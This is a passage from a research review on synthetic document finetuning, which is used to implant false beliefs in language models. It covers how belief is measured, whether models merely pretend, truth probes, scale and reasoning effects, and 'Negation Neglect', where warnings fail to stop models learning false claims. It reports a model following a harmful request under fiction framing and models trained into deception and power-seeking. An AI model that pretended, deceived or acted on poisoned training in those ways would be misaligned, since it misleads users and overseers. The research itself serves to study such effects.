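The figures in the first column are rough readings from the original charts for egregious facts, adjusted for the amount of training. The honey model's scores came fairly close to these, so the basic finding held up. But an unmodified model scored full marks on all four measures when instructed to pretend that the false fact was true.

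The researcher developed this instruction in stages. Stating the honey claim alone in the system prompt worked poorly on every measure except the first. Adding ten examples of answers that went along with common misconceptions raised the open-ended score. When the researcher replaced the misconceptions with blatant falsehoods, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first president of the United States, the prompted model beat the finetuned model on all four measures. The examples seem to have worked by showing the model that it was supposed to play along.

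The model told to pretend also kept almost all of its score when the researcher added either the warning about false training or a statement of the true fact. This conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' result, though both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. One possible reason is that Slocum and colleagues asked the model to pretend that a universe context was true, whereas the honey claim was a single sentence. Another is that the model had conflicting instructions to pretend and to answer truthfully, and small differences in wording may have determined which it followed. Either way, a high score after the warning is not by itself good evidence that the model believes the claim.

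The researcher considers the objection that any test fails if someone sets out to fool it, as a pregnancy test would if someone added hormones to the sample. A model that hasn't been told to pretend will usually give its real view. This is a fair defence of the measures when the aim is to find out what an ordinary model believes, but a weaker one when researchers use the scores to choose between methods of implanting beliefs, because they could unknowingly select a method that teaches the model to pretend.

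### When a false answer would cause harm

One way to discourage pretence is to make it conflict with another of the model's goals. The same researcher trained Llama on the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink, then wrote questions from users who were about to drink it undiluted. A model that was only pretending to believe the claim should have warned them, while one that believed it should have treated bleach like any other sports drink. Every version of the model, including the finetuned one, scored low.

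The researcher's main guess was that the finetuning had been too light for such an implausible claim. A reader noted that the bleach model also scored poorly on the open-ended and side-by-side measures, and suspected that its training documents contradicted themselves, perhaps because the model writing them did not fully comply. The reader suggested implanting a claim that is harmless by itself, such as "uranium is lighter than air", and asking the model whether it would be safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

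Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test using situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, and compared SDF models with an unmodified model told to pretend. On subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did. This is better evidence against pretence than the warning, because the potential harm gives a pretending model a reason to answer truthfully.

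This evidence is still not conclusive, because some models will evidently give harmful answers while role-playing. The researcher who ran the bleach test also gave DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 a fictional scenario written for Claude. R1 complied with a harmful request even when the text was marked as fiction and R1 noted this in its reasoning.

### Standard truth probes

Truth probes can avoid the problem of pretence because they use a model's activations instead of its answers. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 general-knowledge statements made from multiple-choice questions about which category something belongs to. For instance, a question might describe a Colombian airline and offer "company" and "artist" as categories. The resulting statement is true if it uses the right category and false otherwise.

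The researchers recorded the activation *x* at the last token of each statement, in layer 35 of the model. They then used logistic regression to fit

p(true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where σ is the same function as in the probe for the small Llama models, and the fitting procedure chooses the direction *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the true statements from the false ones. None of these statements concerned an implanted fact.

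Slocum and colleagues next applied the probe to questions about the implanted facts, each filled in once with the true answer and once with the false one. For gravity, the true answer is the inverse-square law and the false one is the inverse-cube law. The implant succeeds on this test if the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true one as false. They explain that a probe that classified the statements correctly would suggest that the model "knows" the truth even if its answers don't show it.

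After SDF, the probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except when the implanted claims were the most egregious. The same happened after prompting, even though prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged. So a standard probe cannot show that a belief is firmly held, because it may detect only what the model is treating as true in the current conversation. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe's scores for implanted claims fell further in prompted models than in SDF models, which matches the behavioural results.

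The probe was also less reliable on statements written as conversations. It classified implanted facts in this format as true only moderately often, and it made many of the same errors on the unmodified model.

### Adversarial truth probes

A standard probe separates ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, so it can miss an implanted falsehood that differs from genuine knowledge in some other way. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained adversarial probes to find any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

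They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted. This gave 60 subjects, each with true and false statements. They trained a probe on layer 15 activations for 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject, so a probe could not succeed by memorising the subject it was tested on.

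Without the implanted true facts, a probe could learn to label anything resembling the synthetic documents as false. It would then appear to detect falsehood when it was detecting only the method of training. Because the test also included facts that were not implanted, the probe had to work on ordinary knowledge too.

These probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the training, the probes caught more of the before-cutoff facts, though not all, and still missed every after-cutoff fact. So SDF does leave traces of synthetic training, but not enough for the probes to detect every false fact.

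The misses on the three before-cutoff facts are more striking than those on after-cutoff facts. A model has never read about events after its cutoff, so it has little knowledge that could contradict a false account of them. It had probably read the true story for the three before-cutoff facts, yet no single direction that worked on the other subjects could identify the implanted version.

### Why a detected falsehood may still be a belief

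Suppose that two numbers summarise how a model represents a statement: how strongly the model treats the statement as true, and how surprising the wording of its source was. A standard probe might use only the first number, with weights *w* = (1, 0), while an adversarial probe might use *w* = (1, −2). Both probes classify the statement as true if the weighted sum is positive.

| Statement | Representation | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
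|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

In this invented example, the model treats the implanted falsehood as fully true, but the adversarial probe classifies it as false because its source was surprising. Including implanted truths does not prevent the error, because their documents were less surprising. Similarly, people can remember that a fact came from an astonishing news story without doubting the fact.

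Slocum and colleagues found signs of something like this. They analysed an adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, some of which a person can interpret. Some of the 20 features that mattered most to the probe responded to normal or cautious choices and pushed its reading towards "true". This fits the researchers' synthetic documents, which contain many words of surprise.

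Two other features that pushed the reading towards "false" are harder to dismiss. One responded to conspiracy theories, and the other to impossible "what if" questions, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant. The first is expected in any probe trained to recognise ordinary falsehoods. The second may mean that the model stores some implanted facts as hypotheticals, which would be much closer to not believing them. The analysis does not establish how much either feature responds to the implanted facts themselves.

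*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found that finetuning on false facts makes truth in general harder to read with a linear probe, so a probe could miss a false claim because it has become less sensitive. Slocum and colleagues partly guard against this by checking that their probes still classify genuine knowledge accurately. The Jacobian lens, a different way of reading activations, gives further evidence about whether a model represents a claim as false.

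### Surface or depth?

Before most of these tests existed, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in an online discussion of Wang and colleagues' study that SDF beliefs would be brittle. He expected the false facts to affect mainly a "surface layer" of responses. He thought a deeper part of the model, which learned to predict text of every kind, was probably already tracking whether documents sounded synthetic. He compared the models to Communist Party members in Soviet Russia, who learned the claims printed in *Pravda* and repeated them when appropriate but might not have truly believed them. He thought a model that reflected on its implanted facts might recognise many of them as lies.

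Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on both SDF studies, did not find the comparison convincing. The training used documents that looked like web pages and contained no conversation, rather than teaching a chatbot to recite propaganda, and the chatbot then repeated their false claims as its own. Even when researchers told the model about the technique and asked what was true, it could not identify the synthetic beliefs. Marks accepted that the question was mostly empirical and could go either way.

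Kulveit agreed on that point but thought some natural experiments already existed. Developers had trained models to say that they had no goals or no self-awareness, claims he regarded as false or misleading. The models repeated these claims, but a user could sometimes lead the models to doubt them. He therefore doubted that implanted beliefs would stay stable as models got better at examining their own thinking.

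Slocum and colleagues' results partly support both Kulveit and Marks. Much as Kulveit predicted, models repeat egregious facts in some settings but reject them on inspection. Subtle and before-cutoff facts mostly survive, as Marks expected. Kulveit was also right that a model can recognise the documents as synthetic, though this did not stop Llama from learning their claims.

Marks's claim that models cannot pick out their synthetic beliefs needs some qualification. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked them to identify it. After plain SDF, some models mentioned the implanted subject. One trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, named the drug as one topic on which its information might be wrong. But models mentioned their implanted subject about equally often when told that the new information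 was true, so they were apparently responding to the subject's prominence rather than the claim's falsity. Adding ordinary web text and the document tag almost removed the effect.

Asking models a simpler question, whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, worked better. They often named the implanted fact, probably because the training documents had described it as surprising. An auditor could use this question to find an implanted belief, though a model can describe a belief as unusual and still hold it.

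Another participant in the discussion thought that lasting deception would require far more thorough documents. Researchers would have to rewrite every part of the original training text that touched on the fact or its indirect consequences. If cake recipes called for frozen butter, for example, cooks would shop differently. On this view, an implanted fact is brittle because related facts still fit the old version, and deceiving a more capable model would require a larger set of consistent falsehoods.

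Kulveit also objected to deliberately misleading models, which he said creates an adversarial relationship and makes them more paranoid and distressed. Marks agreed that this was a concern for widely used models, but less so for research. He suggested that developers could tell a model they had used the technique, as a virology lecturer might tell students that the course includes some false information to hinder anyone planning to make weapons. Kulveit replied that finetuning is one of the closest things a model has to trusted instruction, and that admitting to lies there would teach it to distrust every source. If he is right, repeated use of SDF could make later implants less stable.

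### Training the model to tell the difference

Another researcher in the same discussion thought that the existing behavioural tests gave decent evidence about present models, but would not trust them with powerful models that understood their situation. As a stricter test, the researcher proposed teaching a model 100 false facts, training it to distinguish true facts from false ones using 50 of them, and then testing it on the other 50.

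The training strongly rewards the model for using any information it has that distinguishes the planted facts from true ones. A model that had been hiding its doubts would learn to express them, and should do so for the remaining 50 facts as well. If it still could not separate those 50 from true facts, it would probably have no usable information that they were false.

The test would need to include genuine facts. If every training question concerned an implanted falsehood, a model that believed all of them could get full marks by learning to give the opposite of its usual answer. That strategy would also work perfectly on the other 50, even if the model doubted none of them. Implanted true facts would be useful too, for the same reason as in the adversarial probes. On a final test of 50 false claims and 50 true ones, a model that guessed would get about 50 right, with a standard deviation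 of 5, so a score of 65 would be strong evidence that it had some general way to tell them apart.

Neither of the two main SDF studies ran this test. The researcher who proposed it expected the models in Wang and colleagues' study to fail, just as models taught false facts had failed in the researcher's earlier work on removing dangerous knowledge. The adversarial probes are the closest substitute because they are also trained on some implanted facts and tested on others. They detected most of the false facts, which suggests that most would fail the stricter test too. The few they missed might also fail, because a probe can use only one direction in one layer, while finetuning can draw on the whole model.

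## Whether larger and longer-reasoning models notice

Llama 3.3 70B kept most of its implanted facts under challenge, but a more capable model might reject more of them, because it remembers more true facts that contradict them and is better at finding contradictions. Sutradhar and Roger raise this possibility for false facts supplied in a prompt, since stronger models have firmer prior knowledge and may be better at examining their own thinking. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, by the researcher who ran the honey and bleach experiments, predicts that such deception will stop working once models are intelligent enough, because it would have to become implausibly sophisticated.

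The prediction also tests how a model's facts are connected. If those connections expose falsehoods, models with more connections should expose more falsehoods.

### Why size could work either way

The opposite is also plausible, because larger models tend to generalise better from a small amount of finetuning text, which should help them absorb a false story as well as a true one.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two effects compete. Suppose that before training on the documents, a small model gives a false claim odds of 1 to 100, while a large model, which is more accurate on the subject, gives it odds of 1 to 10,000. If the documents multiply the odds by 1,000 in both models, the small model ends at 10 to 1, or 91 per cent, and the large model at 1 to 10, or 9 per cent. But if the large model learns more from each document, so that its odds rise a millionfold, it ends at 100 to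 1, or 99 per cent.

In one model, Llama 3.3 70B, implants worked less well the less probable the claim was before training, which supports the first effect. Researchers have to compare models of different sizes to find out whether better learning makes up for firmer knowledge.

### Belief in models of different sizes

Slocum and colleagues made this comparison with six of their false facts: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the knowledge cutoff. They implanted the facts in open models from Meta (Llama 3), Google (Gemma 3) and Alibaba (Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3), ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

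In every family, the larger models believed the false facts at least as much as the smaller ones. On open-ended questions, belief rates changed little with size because they were already near their maximum. Belief rose with size on the multiple-choice test that offered both the true and the false version, and on the side-by-side comparison. The side-by-side result is the most informative, because a model with better knowledge and judgement should have found it easier to pick the true description. The researchers suggest that the larger models learned more from the documents.

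The researchers then tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family in the study. Because OpenAI's finetuning service did not accept plain documents, the researchers trained these models on invented conversations that reinforced the false facts. The implants worked exceptionally well, and best in GPT-4.1, the largest model in the series. The different training format means these results can't be compared directly with those for the open models, but the trend with model size is the same.

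The researchers developed their method by trial and error on Llama 3 70B, which then had the highest belief rates of the open models. They could not tell whether Llama is unusually easy to convince or whether they had tuned the method to suit it. Gemma and Qwen 3 sometimes scored about 20 per cent lower on the two harder tests. Qwen 3's lower scores came with its reasoning mode switched off, but if reasoning exposed the falsehoods, one would expect lower scores with it on. Tuning to Llama cannot easily explain the rise in the GPT-4.1 series, which the researchers had not used to develop the method.

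The flat and rising trends are evidence against the simple prediction that better-informed models reject more falsehoods. Prior knowledge may still matter in larger models but be outweighed by better learning, as in the second version of the invented example. The researchers describe the trends by family and by test rather than by plausibility class, so a rise in belief in the other four facts could hide a fall in belief in the two egregious ones.

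The size tests also cover only belief in the fact itself, not the bakery budget and similar questions, so they don't establish whether a false fact spreads further in a larger model. The truth-probe study of two small Llama models found less spread in the larger one, but it tested only three facts. Slocum and colleagues also didn't repeat their critique test or their adversarial probes at different sizes. They ran the probes on an 8-billion-parameter model to save computing, and cited the size results to justify that choice. But a larger model could answer questions in line with a false fact and still represent it more distinctly from genuine knowledge than a smaller model does.

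### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they answer, and often do better on hard problems when they write more. Slocum and colleagues implanted the same mix of facts (two egregious, two subtle and two before-cutoff) in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways.

| Method | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Thinking steps | They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before the answer |
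| Depth of analysis | They asked for increasingly long and rigorous reasoning from first principles |
| Simulated time | They asked the model to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day |
| Budget forcing | They fixed the number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer reasoning and stopping the model from ending early |

Under all four methods, the model had time to find a contradiction and was also told to think critically about the question, how reliable its knowledge was, and possible contradictions with other facts it knew.

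Neither larger models nor longer reasoning made much difference. None of the methods consistently lowered belief on open-ended questions, whether the facts were egregious or plausible. Longer reasoning was also largely ineffective in the side-by-side comparison. Slocum and colleagues report that in the cake example, the model stuck with 450°F even after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because beyond that point the model only repeated itself until it ran out of space. That is short by current standards, but a higher token limit would not have helped this model on a question about cake temperatures. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred extra words of reflection do not dislodge an implanted belief in Qwen3-32B. It did not test what happens when a model can keep reasoning productively for much longer.

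### Why the model rarely changed sides

If extra reasoning helped a model uncover a falsehood, some reasoning traces should start out agreeing with the false fact and end up agreeing with the true one. Slocum and colleagues counted how often this happened and how often the reverse did. Each kind of switch occurred in at most 10 per cent of cases. Switches to the true fact could therefore lower the belief rate by at most ten percentage points, and switches to the false one would offset some of that.

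When the model did change sides, it usually switched to the true version of egregious facts and to the false version of more plausible ones. Reasoning seems to have moved the model towards whichever version had more support in its weights after training, which for plausible facts was often the implanted one.

Slocum and colleagues offer two readings. One is that SDF beliefs are firm enough to withstand reasoning. The other is that the models know enough to expose the falsehood, but nobody has trained them to use their reasoning to question their own beliefs. Developers mostly reward reasoning that solves problems, and a model solving a physics problem gains little from doubting the law of gravity. Future training might reward such doubt to improve a model's judgement. The researchers also think questioning deeply held facts may remain a niche skill that most tasks don't require, in which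 case developers would have little reason to train it.

If the implanted beliefs are firm in themselves, more capable reasoners should keep them. But if the models only lack the habit of doubting themselves, one change in training could undo many implants at once. Qwen3-32B sometimes moved towards the truth on egregious false facts, which gives some support to the second reading because it shows the model using its older knowledge against an implant. Such changes were rare even when the model was told to look for contradictions, which fits either reading.

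The model also reasons with the same weights that the researchers changed. It cannot consult an outside source, and it may recall the invented studies and experts from the training documents as evidence for an implanted fact. Longer reasoning may therefore produce more reasons to keep the belief. In the debates with Claude, SDF models defended false claims with supporting details of this kind. A document with the true account substantially lowered Llama 3.3 70B's belief in the false claims, which suggests that SDF models need outside evidence more than they need extra time to reason.

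### Telling models about the technique

A capable model might also notice an implanted fact without finding any contradiction. Published descriptions of SDF will appear in the training text of later models. A model trained on them might suspect that SDF had been used on it, then disregard the synthetic documents or pretend to believe them.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether knowing about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) makes a model less likely to believe implanted facts. They used Anthropic's first public article on SDF, after removing references to the false facts they were testing. In one version, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the article before training it on the synthetic documents, to imitate a model that had learned about SDF during its original training. In the other, they put the article in the system prompt of a model that already held a false belief. Neither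 version lowered belief in the implanted facts.

The version with the article in the prompt is the stronger test, because training on paraphrases may have given the model only a shallow knowledge of SDF. Paraphrases of a universe context similarly did little to improve indirect reasoning. A model trained on paraphrases of one article might be able to explain what SDF is without using that knowledge when asked about a vote in Kansas.

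Information that a technique exists also doesn't show where someone has used it. The redacted article didn't identify which of the model's many beliefs was false, and doubting all of them equally would not have helped. To use the information, the model would have needed to detect some difference between implanted facts and the rest. The adversarial probes found such differences in the activations for most implanted facts, but a classifier trained on labelled examples may pick up differences that the model itself does not use.

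### Recognising synthetic documents

A model might notice that a fact was implanted because the training documents look artificial. The original Llama 3.3 70B judged such documents highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic, but it still learned false claims from them.

Each finetuned model rated the documents about its own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model had. For some of the plausible facts, such as the Kansas vote and the drug approval, the finetuned models rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The documents probably look more natural after training because they agree with what the model now believes. An implant may therefore weaken one of the signs the model could have used to detect it.

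The rewriting step is meant partly to remove giveaways such as unfilled placeholders. Further rounds of rewriting had little effect on the original Llama's ratings and made the documents look slightly more realistic to the finetuned models. Claude 4 Sonnet, a more capable model, found the rewritten documents more synthetic than the drafts. It evidently picked up signs that Llama missed, so more capable models seem better at detecting synthetic documents. The test did not involve training Claude on the documents, however, so it does not show whether better detection would have protected Claude from learning the claims.

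Language models also write a great deal of true text, so recognising that a machine wrote a page is at most weak evidence that its claims are false. An explicit warning is much stronger evidence, yet warnings in the training documents reduced belief only for egregious facts. Training a model in conversations to pretend that the false facts were true did protect it. Once the researchers removed the instruction to pretend, the model stopped going along with the claims. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training changed a role the model could play without changing its ordinary beliefs.

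If that account is right, recognising the documents as fake would not protect a more capable model from an implanted fact unless it also treated them as fiction while learning from them.

### The San Francisco earthquake

In an online discussion, a researcher described an informal observation that looks very similar. They had trained Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on documents claiming that a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked what major events had happened in San Francisco that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as fictional. In some traces it attributed the event to *San Andreas*, a 2015 disaster film.

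Kimi K2.5 had learned the claim, since it recalled the earthquake from a question that did not mention one. It then rejected the claim before answering, which Qwen3-32B rarely did. The grounds for rejecting it were unusually strong, because a city's destruction would have affected almost everything written about San Francisco since 2023, and a well-known film could explain where the story had come from. No such film exists for a false result in a Kansas referendum. The researcher suggested, with low confidence, that a model can set a false claim aside in this way only if it can fit the claim into some existing fiction.

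The observation is weak evidence about capability. The researcher saw the same behaviour only occasionally with other false facts, and later thought that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had probably been too low. A more thorough implant might have prevented the doubt. The researcher also checked the training documents for mentions of fiction and found nothing obvious, though this doesn't rule out subtler cues. Without a smaller model trained on the same documents, there is no way to tell whether Kimi K2.5's size affected the result.

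Even so, the case shows that connected knowledge can expose a falsehood without removing it. The model retained the earthquake story but classified it as something from a film. The feature for impossible hypotheticals in Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe was earlier, tentative evidence of something similar.

### Larger models that recall a fact but don't use it

Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research describe a more common problem in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. They used SDF mainly on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open reasoning models from OpenAI. Their models often recalled an implanted fact well when asked about it directly, but did not bring it up in the tasks for which the researchers had implanted it, so it had no effect on the models' reasoning or actions.

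This is the isolated-answer pattern, in reasoning models that had learned from full documents. Højmark and Scheurer attribute it to the task not prompting the models to recall the fact, though it could look like a sign that more capable models recognize implanted facts as false. Their remedies support their explanation. They dropped the document tag, and in some experiments the ordinary web text, so that models would recall the implanted facts more readily. They also wrote documents closer to the eventual task. For the task of reworking a TypeScript program, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect. A document about what those regulators require when someone reworks TypeScript services linked the fact to the task more strongly.

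The most effective remedy was placing the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents. It worked only in some models, while others began writing like web pages and became much worse as assistants. If the models had been rejecting the facts as false, documents closer to the test probably would not have helped. But the results with these remedies tell us less about spread, because the researchers had written the link between fact and task into the training text.

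Højmark and Scheurer think it plausible that the problem mainly affects smaller models, since larger ones tend to form more general representations of a concept, but they did not compare belief or use across model sizes. Their training set had about as many tokens as that of Slocum and colleagues, 20.5 million, but in about 9,600 long documents instead of 40,000 short ones. They think shorter documents might have given more variety. Less variety could account for part of the weak spread.

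SDF can also make a capable model less capable. After training, gpt-oss-120b ended between 2 and 10 per cent of its answers in gibberish, usually because it failed to stop, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. Some of the finetuned models also scored lower on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following. A finetuned model that misses a contradiction may therefore have lost some of the ability needed to find one. A researcher who responded to the post reported avoiding this loss in Nemotron 3 120B, an open model from Nvidia, by using SDF before the final stage of training, which turns a model into an assistant. The researcher reported that the resulting model acted on the implanted knowledge and performed as well as a version without it, though the full results had not yet been published.

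### How far the tested models lag behind

These experiments used models several generations behind those available in October 2026, and both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B date from April 2025. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the size tests, answers without a separate reasoning stage. Qwen3-32B reasons but is much smaller than the leading models. So Slocum and colleagues tested high capability and long reasoning mostly in different models, whereas current frontier models have both.

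Sutradhar and Roger's study used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its universe contexts and Claude Sonnet 5 to write its documents, but the models trained on those documents had only 7 billion to 27 billion weights. Sutradhar and Roger leave the effect of scale to future work, and ask whether training on more false facts could offset a stronger model's better introspection.

A trend from 1 billion to 72 billion weights is some reason to expect SDF to keep working in somewhat larger models. It is weak evidence about a model with a new ability, such as a trained habit of checking its own beliefs, because none of the models in the trend had that ability. Slocum and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the method will be in highly capable future systems.

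Current models also often work with a search tool, so they could come across the true account during an ordinary task, without having to discover a contradiction by reflection. An implanted fact may therefore last only until a model with web access has a reason to look it up.

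## Negation Neglect: training on documents that say the claim is false

A model often stops repeating an implanted falsehood when the prompt includes a true account of the event. Warnings in the training documents that the claim is false have done very little to keep models from learning it as true, even when the claim never appears without a warning.

### Disclaimers and pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a disclaimer to the top of every synthetic document. The shortest version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Another, written to be hard to overlook, called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The disclaimers lowered models' belief in egregious false facts but had little or no effect on their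 belief in more plausible ones.

When asked whether a document with a disclaimer was trustworthy, the models found the disclaimer and recognised the content as false. Putting the warning in training conversations instead of documents changed little. It worked slightly better in the user's message than at the start of the assistant's reply, but in both places it reduced belief only in egregious facts.

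An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained a model on invented conversations, each beginning with a system prompt that gave the false universe context, labelled it as false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When tested without this prompt, the model believed none of the implanted facts. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. It prevented belief in egregious facts and substantially lowered scores on the side-by-side comparison, but it did not fully prevent belief in the more plausible facts.

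Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed only a role. A simpler possibility is that the model produced the right replies by copying from the system prompt, which contained the whole false story. Training changes the weights only as far as it improves the model's predictions, and copying would have left little to improve.

A short unpublished experiment by another team, led by Harry Mayne and Lev McKinney, supports the second explanation. They put a paragraph describing a false claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the reply, which was a full synthetic document. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, although the researchers mentioned no instruction to pretend. This could also explain why the instruction worked less well in documents. If the model was also trained to produce the opening summary, it would have learned the false story from it.

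Training a model to give answers it takes to be false may also have side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used 12 facts for which the original model strongly preferred the true version. One dataset contained instructions to answer according to the false version and never acknowledge that it was false. Finetuning on it made the model misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers would not want. A second dataset described the alternative world in detail and included a statement that the model knew the false version to be true. Finetuning on this one produced a different degree of misalignment.

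### Six fabricated claims

In May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues published a study that used much heavier warnings than Slocum and colleagues had used. They called the result Negation Neglect. Two of their six fabricated claims were that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming.

For each claim, a language model first wrote varied documents that treated it as true. According to *Les grands modèles de langage continuent de croire à des affirmations fausses*, a French news report on the study, these included imitation newspaper columns and Reddit comments, with supporting details such as Sheeran's Olympic training programme. The researchers then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document warning that it was false and should not be believed. In a heavier version,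 they also put reminders immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Documents in this version averaged 1,684 tokens, more than three times the length of a typical document in Slocum and colleagues' study.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open Alibaba model with 397 billion weights. The researchers trained a separate copy for each claim. The table gives average belief rates as percentages.

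| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3 |

Belief rose by 89.9 percentage points without the warnings and by 86.1 with them, so the warnings reduced the increase by only about 4 per cent. Repeating the warnings around every sentence produced a similar belief rate.

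These warnings seem to have reduced belief even less than the disclaimers in the earlier study, which at least had an effect on egregious facts. Sheeran's medal is hardly more believable than baking cakes at 450°F, so the difference may instead come from how well the claims were implanted. Mayne and colleagues had changed the SDF procedure in ways that, in their experience, implanted claims more effectively. The egregious facts in the earlier study were the hardest to implant even without disclaimers, and a warning may matter more when a claim is already hard to implant. The two sets of claims also conflict with different kinds of knowledge, since a singer's medal contradicts news reports about one race, while inverse-cube gravity contradicts much of physics.

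### What the questions measured

The researchers wrote 50 questions of four types for each claim. The types included open-ended questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and robustness questions meant to test whether the model had only learned to repeat the claim.

Some questions were about a consequence of the claim. In one example quoted in the French report, a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asks who would have won a race against Sheeran in 2024, and by how much. The false story gives Sheeran's winning time as 9.79 seconds, so he would have won by 2.21 seconds if he had repeated it. Models trained on the false documents answered that Sheeran would win by a considerable margin. The question does not mention the Olympics, so the model had to recall the claim and apply it. This takes only one short step, while the bakery's maintenance budget would require several.

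A high belief rate doesn't guarantee that a model will use a falsehood when it makes decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. When asked about the facts directly, the models trained on false documents chose the false answer between 95.8 and 100 per cent of the time. In a game called Guess the Capital, where a fixed procedure turns a model's factual answers into a choice of card, the false training increased choices of the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The study did not test warnings, but it is a reason to be careful with the figure of 88.6 per cent.

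### Which denials work

Mayne and colleagues next added the truth to the warnings, for example that the American sprinter Noah Lyles had really won the race. Average belief fell to 39.9 per cent and stayed highest for the more plausible claims. A correction therefore helps more than a warning alone, presumably because it gives the model another answer to learn. Even so, considerable belief remained in claims that the model had originally treated as false.

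A correction may also change only part of a false story. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models still produced the claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer produced the inflated number of arrests. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording led to this claim even when the number in the training text was held at 24.

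Negation worked much better when it was in the same sentence as the claim. Mayne and colleagues generated new documents that described two of the claims as myths, in sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Training on these documents produced belief rates of 0 and 7 per cent.

The 7 per cent belief rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, was a dentist. The model's open-ended answers denied this, but it still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill a gap in a sentence. Its training data contained nothing about Holloway except that he was not a dentist, so "dentist" was the obvious word to associate with him. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6 per cent. Most of the original 7 per cent therefore seems to have been word association, much like the "Carminowe" answers that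 a weight-edited model could get right by repetition.

Denials within the sentence that states a claim can also outweigh documents that support it. In an experiment left out of the paper, half the documents asserted the claim and half denied it in this way. One of the researchers recalled that belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero.

The team tried four labels other than "false" on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model in the same series. One described the documents as fiction, another gave the claim a 3 per cent probability of being true, and a third attributed it to an unreliable source. Average belief rose from 12.0 per cent before training to above 97 per cent with all four labels.

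Negation Neglect also appeared in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. The largest Qwen model has more than five times as many weights as the largest open model in Slocum and colleagues' size tests, so greater size has not prevented the effect so far. Kimi K2.5 had sometimes dismissed the San Francisco earthquake claim as fiction, but warnings in the documents did not seem to make it much more likely to dismiss a claim this way.

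### From facts to behaviour

The same problem can affect the behaviour a model learns. The researchers generated conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, and began each with a warning that a model should not respond this way. The behaviours included deception, seeking power and giving harmful advice, according to a Czech news report, CDR.cz's *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež*.

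After training on these texts, Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often as after training on the conversations without the warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to those in the training texts. It did not occur in every model, so the evidence here is weaker than for factual claims.

### Why training favours the claim

For a document with *N* tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), training lowers the average loss

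L = −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Whenever a document states that Sheeran won gold, predicting that sentence lowers the loss, even if the document opens with a warning that the claim is false. Predicting the warning also lowers the loss, but only where the warning appears. No term in the loss rewards the model for combining the two and concluding that Sheeran did not win. In the sentence "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model has to predict "not" where it might otherwise have stated the claim. This may be why the position of the negation matters so much.

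However, the formula does not force the model to believe the claim. Learning that Sheeran won would help the model predict the documents, but so would learning that documents with these warnings tell a false story in which he won. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn that the story is false, and whether it retains that knowledge.

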